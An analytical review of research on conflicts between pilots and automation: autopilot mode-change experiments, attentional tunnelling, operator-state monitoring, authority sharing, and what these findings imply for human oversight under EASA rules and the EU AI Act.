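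The first conflict came soon after take-off, when the controller told the pilot to level off below another aircraft. The speed came within 5 knots of the maximum, and the autopilot began climbing to slow the aircraft down. Later, a gust briefly pushed the aircraft over its speed limit just below 11,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft kept climbing. The overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm, because the system could not sound both at once. Finally, during a high-speed descent, the autopilot's overspeed protection required a climb while the target altitude was below the aircraft. Because these instructions conflicted, the autopilot levelled off.

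| What the autopilot did | Pilots who met the conflict | Noticed, in the tables | Noticed, in the text | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed instead of levelling off | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Disconnected near the target altitude | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The tables and the text differ, perhaps because the tables count reactions during the flight, while the text seems to rely partly on what pilots said afterwards. One pilot avoided the unwanted climb by slowing down in time, and another never flew fast enough to interrupt the descent.

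Pilots who missed the unwanted climb said they had been busy entering the controller's instructions. When the autopilot disconnected, by contrast, they were watching the altimeter because they were approaching their target height, but half of them still needed more than 18 seconds to solve the problem, although they only had to press the autopilot button. In the interrupted descent, only one pilot reported understanding what had happened, and the others thought the autopilot had failed. They had noticed the change without understanding it, whereas the model assumes that a trained pilot who notices a change will understand it.

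Success rates differed statistically significantly between the three conflicts (Cochran's Q = 6.4, p < 0.05), but pilots had a smaller margin for error in the first. They failed it if they rose more than 100 feet above the assigned height, which takes six seconds at the autopilot's climb rate of 1,000 feet per minute. In the other two, the margin was 500 feet.

The experiment gives good evidence that pilots can fail to handle these three mode changes even when they have just practised them. It gives weaker evidence for the method used to identify them, because it did not test pilots on comparable mode changes that the model had classed as safe. The criterion for success was also lenient, since the authors counted a prediction as confirmed if some pilots failed to solve the conflict. They acknowledge that the method may miss conflicts, that every pilot met the three in the same order, and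 that light-aircraft pilots have less experience of automation than airline pilots.

### Remedies and later models

Pizziol and colleagues suggest three remedies. Designers can change the mode logic, which seems most effective but is not always possible. An autopilot, for example, has to disconnect when the aircraft leaves the range of speeds at which the autopilot can fly it. Designers can also improve the feedback, for instance by explaining on the display that the aircraft has levelled off because it is flying too fast. Finally, airlines can give pilots recurrent training. The experiment gives little reason to rely on training alone, since most of these pilots failed two of the three conflicts straight after being trained.

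*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) also supports better feedback. It recommends that systems announce each mode change clearly, keep the current mode always visible, and show what will trigger the next change. The MD-88 display did not do the last of these. But a message helps only if the pilot notices and understands it, and the 2014 model could not represent partial or mistaken understanding.

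Pizziol's doctoral thesis, *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems* (2013), extended the model to handle this uncertainty and to detect conflicts during a flight. After the autopilot announces a change, the extended model allows for the possibility that the pilot understood it, missed it or misread it. If the pilot then does something odd, the software checks whether a missed message would explain it. The thesis also proposed a scale for how far an operator can undo an action, a subject that Pizziol, Tessier and colleagues pursued in *Action reversibility in human-machine systems* (2015).

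Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, also reasons backwards from actions, but uses a formal logic of knowledge and belief. Its central rule is that pilots do only what they believe to be safe, so an unsafe action implies that the pilot lacked some information. Ahrenbach applied it to the 2009 loss of Air France 447. Ice had probably blocked an airspeed sensor, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls entered a mode without some of the usual protection against stalling. Ahrenbach infers from the pilot's strong nose-up commands that the pilot believed the protection was still active. This inference depends on the central rule, which does not allow for a startled pilot who acts without forming any belief about safety.

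Other researchers have tried to build better models of the human. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, conclude that these remain considerably harder to develop than models of machines or their surroundings. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) learns a simpler model from the behaviour of a computer simulation of human thinking. A program then looks for a strategy by which the automation can work safely with that simulated person. If it finds none, the designers refine the model or change what the automation can do. The simulated person behaves more like a real one than the perfectly informed pilot of 2014 did, but is still a simulation, so the method has not yet been tested in the way that Pizziol and colleagues tested theirs.

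## What the findings imply for human oversight

The ten pilots in the 2014 test could take over from the autopilot at any time, yet most failed to solve two of its three unexpected mode changes. Tessier and Dehais had already complained in 2012 that designers often treat the operator as "an infallible resort", someone who can always step in when the machine cannot handle a situation.

Tessier and Dehais thought people should keep supervising machines. They wrote that algorithms can do only what their designers built them to do, so a human has to be able to take over in unknown situations. They added that a human must make some decisions, such as military ones. They also cited studies in which robots did better over time with human help than when left alone. But they objected that engineers plan for the machine's failures and neglect the operator's.

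Tessier and Dehais also described a "vicious circle". An unexpected change of plan sets the human and the machine against each other, the conflict narrows the operator's attention, and the operator's picture of the situation gets worse, which prolongs the conflict. Together with the complaint, this suggests an argument that they did not set out in this form:

1. Designers keep a human as the fallback for situations the automation cannot handle.
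2. Those situations tend to bring the human and the machine into conflict.
3. Conflict can narrow the human's attention so much that he or she misses the information needed to respond.
4. A human with the right to intervene may therefore be unable to use it when it matters most.

### How well the argument holds up

Designers do rely on people in this way, but in an airliner the fallback is a crew of two who check each other. The GHOST and robot experiments tested people working alone. But a second person does not always help. Dehais's undated slides, *Approche neuroscientifique de la persistance dans l'erreur*, describe a simulator study with airline captains and first officers. A strong tailwind forced a late change of runway on the approach to Hamburg and cut 25 nautical miles from the distance left to fly. Landing was impossible, but half of the pilots flying persisted with it. They averaged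 8,900 flying hours. The slides mention both ten pilots and eight crews, so it is unclear how many people "half" refers to.

It is harder to show that the situations automation cannot handle are also the ones that cause conflict. In the ground-robot experiment, the machine was right and the operators' mistake was to keep intervening. That is weak evidence of whether a supervisor can stop a faulty machine, which is the opposite task. In GHOST, the pilots' conflict was with the fog, not with the automation. The 2014 test is the most relevant because the pilots had to correct the autopilot, but they noticed two of the three mode changes almost every time.

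The evidence that conflict can narrow attention is better, but still mixed. Mercier and colleagues listed where each of 14 operators looked during the robot's return to base. Ten persisted with the target. Three of them looked at none of the three signals, but seven looked at one or two, including one who looked at the battery icon. The four who understood had all looked at the battery and at least one other signal, and they took between 6 and 35 seconds to work out what was happening. Most of those who failed had therefore looked at part of the evidence. They may not have taken it in, or a single signal may have meant little without the others.

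Other operators understood the danger but carried on. Dehais and colleagues reported one such person in the robot experiment, while Tessier and Dehais reported two in what appears to be the same experiment. A more noticeable alarm would not prevent these failures of judgement.

The experiments were also designed to produce tunnelling. The robot mission lasted about four minutes, and the experimenter triggered the failure just as the operator was busiest. This is a sensible way to test whether tunnelling can happen, but it cannot show how often it happens in ordinary work. Even under these conditions, four of the 12 operators who were given no help noticed the problem. The evidence supports the conclusion that a supervisor may be unable to intervene, but not that human oversight generally fails under pressure.

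### A machine that watches the operator

Tessier and Dehais's remedy was to have the machine estimate the operator's state as well as its own. If the machine detected attentional tunnelling, it could change its plan, send a countermeasure or change who had authority.

Their prototype used five measures from the robot experiment. The eye-tracker provided three: the share of time spent looking at the video, the number of screen areas looked at, and the number of shifts between them. The other two were heart rate and its variability. Rules written by experts combined the gaze measures into a focus score and the heart measures into a cardiac stress score, then combined these into a tunnelling score.

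They showed the results for two people, one whom the experimenters had already classed as tunnelled and one who had understood the conflict. For both, the software's alert level rose to high while they were driving the robot by hand, before the battery failed, and stayed high when the conflict began. The alert level matched the experimenters' labels only late in the mission, after the second person had resolved the conflict and their level had fallen back to low over about ten seconds. Until then, it did not show which of the two would understand the problem. Driving a robot up to a target requires concentration, and the measures did not distinguish that from tunnelling.

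In 2011, Dehais and colleagues listed the weaknesses of heart rate as a measure. It varies greatly between people, responds to emotion as well as effort, and changes too slowly to show much over a few seconds. They considered gaze more reliable, partly because it also shows where attention is stuck and so which part of the display to remove. Even so, they had to drop one participant because of technical problems with the head-mounted eye-tracker, which was used in a closed room.

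Eyes are harder to track in a cockpit. Jean-Jacques Speyer worked for years on alertness monitors for Airbus aircraft. His *Point sur les détecteurs d'hypovigilance et d'incapacité des pilotes de lignes* describes a first design that timed how long pilots went without touching the controls. Researchers compared it with brain recordings on night flights between Brussels and New York. Microsleeps did not reliably coincide with inactivity, because drowsy pilots can keep pressing buttons, and the controls may not need any input while a pilot is alert.

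The project then turned to cameras that measured how far the eyelids were closed. Long closures corresponded well with brain waves typical of light sleep, but the software crashed regularly and often failed to find the eyelids. Ground tests of other eye-trackers revealed problems with sunglasses, changing light, large head movements and long calibration.

A stare is also hard to interpret. Speyer lists a fixed gaze as a sign of low alertness, while Dehais and colleagues treat long fixations as a sign of excessive focus. A drowsy pilot needs rousing, but a pilot with tunnelled attention is probably already tense, so a system that relied on the stare alone could apply the wrong remedy.

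The most recent review of such sensors, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), examined whether equipment could replace a second pilot in detecting that the first was incapacitated. It found none that could do so as dependably as a co-pilot, who can see sweating, a change of skin colour or an illogical action, and can ask the pilot what is wrong. Even so, fellow pilots in an older simulation took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues also ruled out electrodes that record the heart or brain, like the chest electrodes in the robot experiment, because they expected pilots to reject them as invasive. Tunnelling is probably harder to detect than incapacitation, since a tunnelled pilot is awake and acting with a purpose.

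Even a fairly accurate detector would raise many false alarms if tunnelling is rare. Suppose pilots are tunnelled in 10 of every 1,000 minutes, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those minutes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general, and it is worse when the system responds to an alarm by hiding an instrument.

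Dehais and colleagues proposed using countermeasures only as a last resort. They also suggested applying them to head-up displays, which project flight data into the pilot's forward view. Pilots can read the same data elsewhere, so briefly removing it from the display would do less harm. These limits would prevent many harmful interventions, but the system would still have to recognise a dangerous situation correctly.

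### Who decides which agent is more capable

Tessier and Dehais wanted the system to give authority to "the most capable agent in the current context", but they did not say who would judge capability. They wanted human supervision because algorithms cannot cope with unknown situations. For the same reason, a machine in an unknown situation would be poorly placed to judge whether it is more capable than the pilot. It might mistake a pilot's correct but unexpected action for a sign of tunnelling.

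Tessier and Dehais recognised part of this problem in other researchers' designs. They noted that if only the machine can change its level of autonomy, operators cannot take over when they believe it is behaving wrongly. If only the human can change it, performance may suffer when the human reacts slowly or makes a mistake. They preferred to let both sides initiate changes, but criticised earlier versions of this idea for leaving unclear who should prevail in a disagreement.

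Their best reply is flight protection, in which an autopilot takes over from a crew about to leave the range of safe flight. The autopilot does not need to assess the pilot's state of mind, because it enforces a limit that engineers set in advance. The same reasoning applies to a robot that takes over the steering to avoid an obstacle. It does not apply to disagreements about what is happening, such as whether a sensor is faulty, where a human supervisor is most valuable.

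### Consent and hidden guidance

Monitoring also requires pilots to accept being watched. Speyer reports that pilots' unions were not firmly opposed to the Airbus system, but they required that records of naps and low alertness stay confidential and that airlines not use the system to reduce the number of pilots on long flights. Speyer himself wanted the system to store nothing, so that pilots would not see it as a policeman. Confidentiality could deny investigators records they might want after an accident.

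Tessier and Dehais listed the operator's acceptance among the open questions. In the same passage they proposed studying ways to influence operators "without disturbing them", including "subliminal" guidance. Such guidance is attractive because an abrupt countermeasure may startle a pilot at a bad moment. But a pilot can disregard a countermeasure they see, as one of the robot operators did, and can't do the same with guidance they are unaware of. Hidden guidance also conflicts with one of their reasons for keeping a human, because a decision that a machine has secretly steered is hardly a human decision. They raised the idea only as a subject for research and described no such system. It is plausible, though, because some GHOST pilots corrected small slips after a prompt and did not remember the help.

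*Momentary lapse of control*, a later review by Dehais and colleagues, develops his earlier comparison between stress and brain injury. It identifies the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlling attention, as crucial for adapting to change. The remedies it discusses are training, cognitive countermeasures and neurostimulation (direct stimulation of the brain). Training leaves the pilot in charge of how to respond, but neurostimulation would need a much stronger case for consent, especially if an employer asked for it.

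ISAE-SUPAERO, where Dehais is a professor, runs a research chair with the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation that has tested measures of pilots' performance, engagement and stress in simulators. Dassault plans to build this kind of monitoring into civil and military aircraft. The partners promise to keep the crew in complete control, but they also want algorithms to decide automatically what to change to improve the team's performance. These aims are compatible only if the crew can refuse the changes.

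### What regulators now require

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Rutten and colleagues to find out whether this would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. They concluded that nobody could currently show that it would be.

Under this proposal, the sleeping pilot is the fallback but may not be able to act in time. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the pilot typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake up, realise what is wrong and put on a mask.

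The results of the project's simulator experiments were more mixed. Four fifths of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Yet crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted solo period as in normal operation. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test how crews perform when an emergency wakes the resting pilot. In another scenario, a pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the second pilot returned.

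EASA accepted the main conclusion. It now wants manufacturers to prove the benefits of a "Smart Cockpit", including equipment that monitors the crew's alertness, in normal two-pilot flights before anyone considers reducing the crew. This order is sensible because a co-pilot is still there when the monitor makes a mistake. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that the agency does not expect a decision on reduced crews until the end of the decade. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further and argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. EASA has also begun work on new rules for flight crew alerting systems, according to its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026*.

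Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends. Because the article requires effective oversight, a stop button that nobody can use in time should not satisfy it. But the article sets no test of whether people can do these things under pressure, which the Toulouse experiments measured.

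These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act in July 2026 to postpone them. According to the law firm VdA, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products from 2 August 2028. Stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, and the rules for them were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

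Aviation is regulated separately. Under Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, lawmakers must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the act. It could therefore ask for the kind of simulator evidence that Article 14 does not require.

### Slower kinds of oversight

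The cockpit results apply only partly to many of the people who oversee AI systems. They will review recommendations about loans, job applicants or medical treatment rather than operate a vehicle, and they will often have minutes or hours for each decision.

A reviewer with time can look again, ask for more information or consult a colleague, so a few seconds of locked attention should matter much less. Removing the display would also make little sense for a reviewer who is reading a file. The robot operators kept to their own plan even though the machine was right, but a reviewer's typical mistake may be to accept the machine's recommendation when it is wrong, out of automation bias. The GHOST and robot experiments did not test for this bias.

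Perseveration is more likely than tunnelling to carry over to human oversight, because it does not depend on speed. A reviewer who has approved a system's recommendations for months may be reluctant to admit that they were wrong, much as a pilot who has invested in a landing is reluctant to abandon it. This is a plausible extension of Dehais's account, but his experiments do not test it.

Slow work also causes problems with attention. Dehais's slides list undemanding tasks, fatigue, long periods on one task and stress among the things that can impair the prefrontal cortex. The solo cruise in the EASA project is probably the closest of these experiments to routine review, since the pilots had little to do but watch a system that was working. They reported being bored throughout. Organisations that rely on human reviewers could test for this by inserting known errors into ordinary work and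 counting how many they catch late in a shift.
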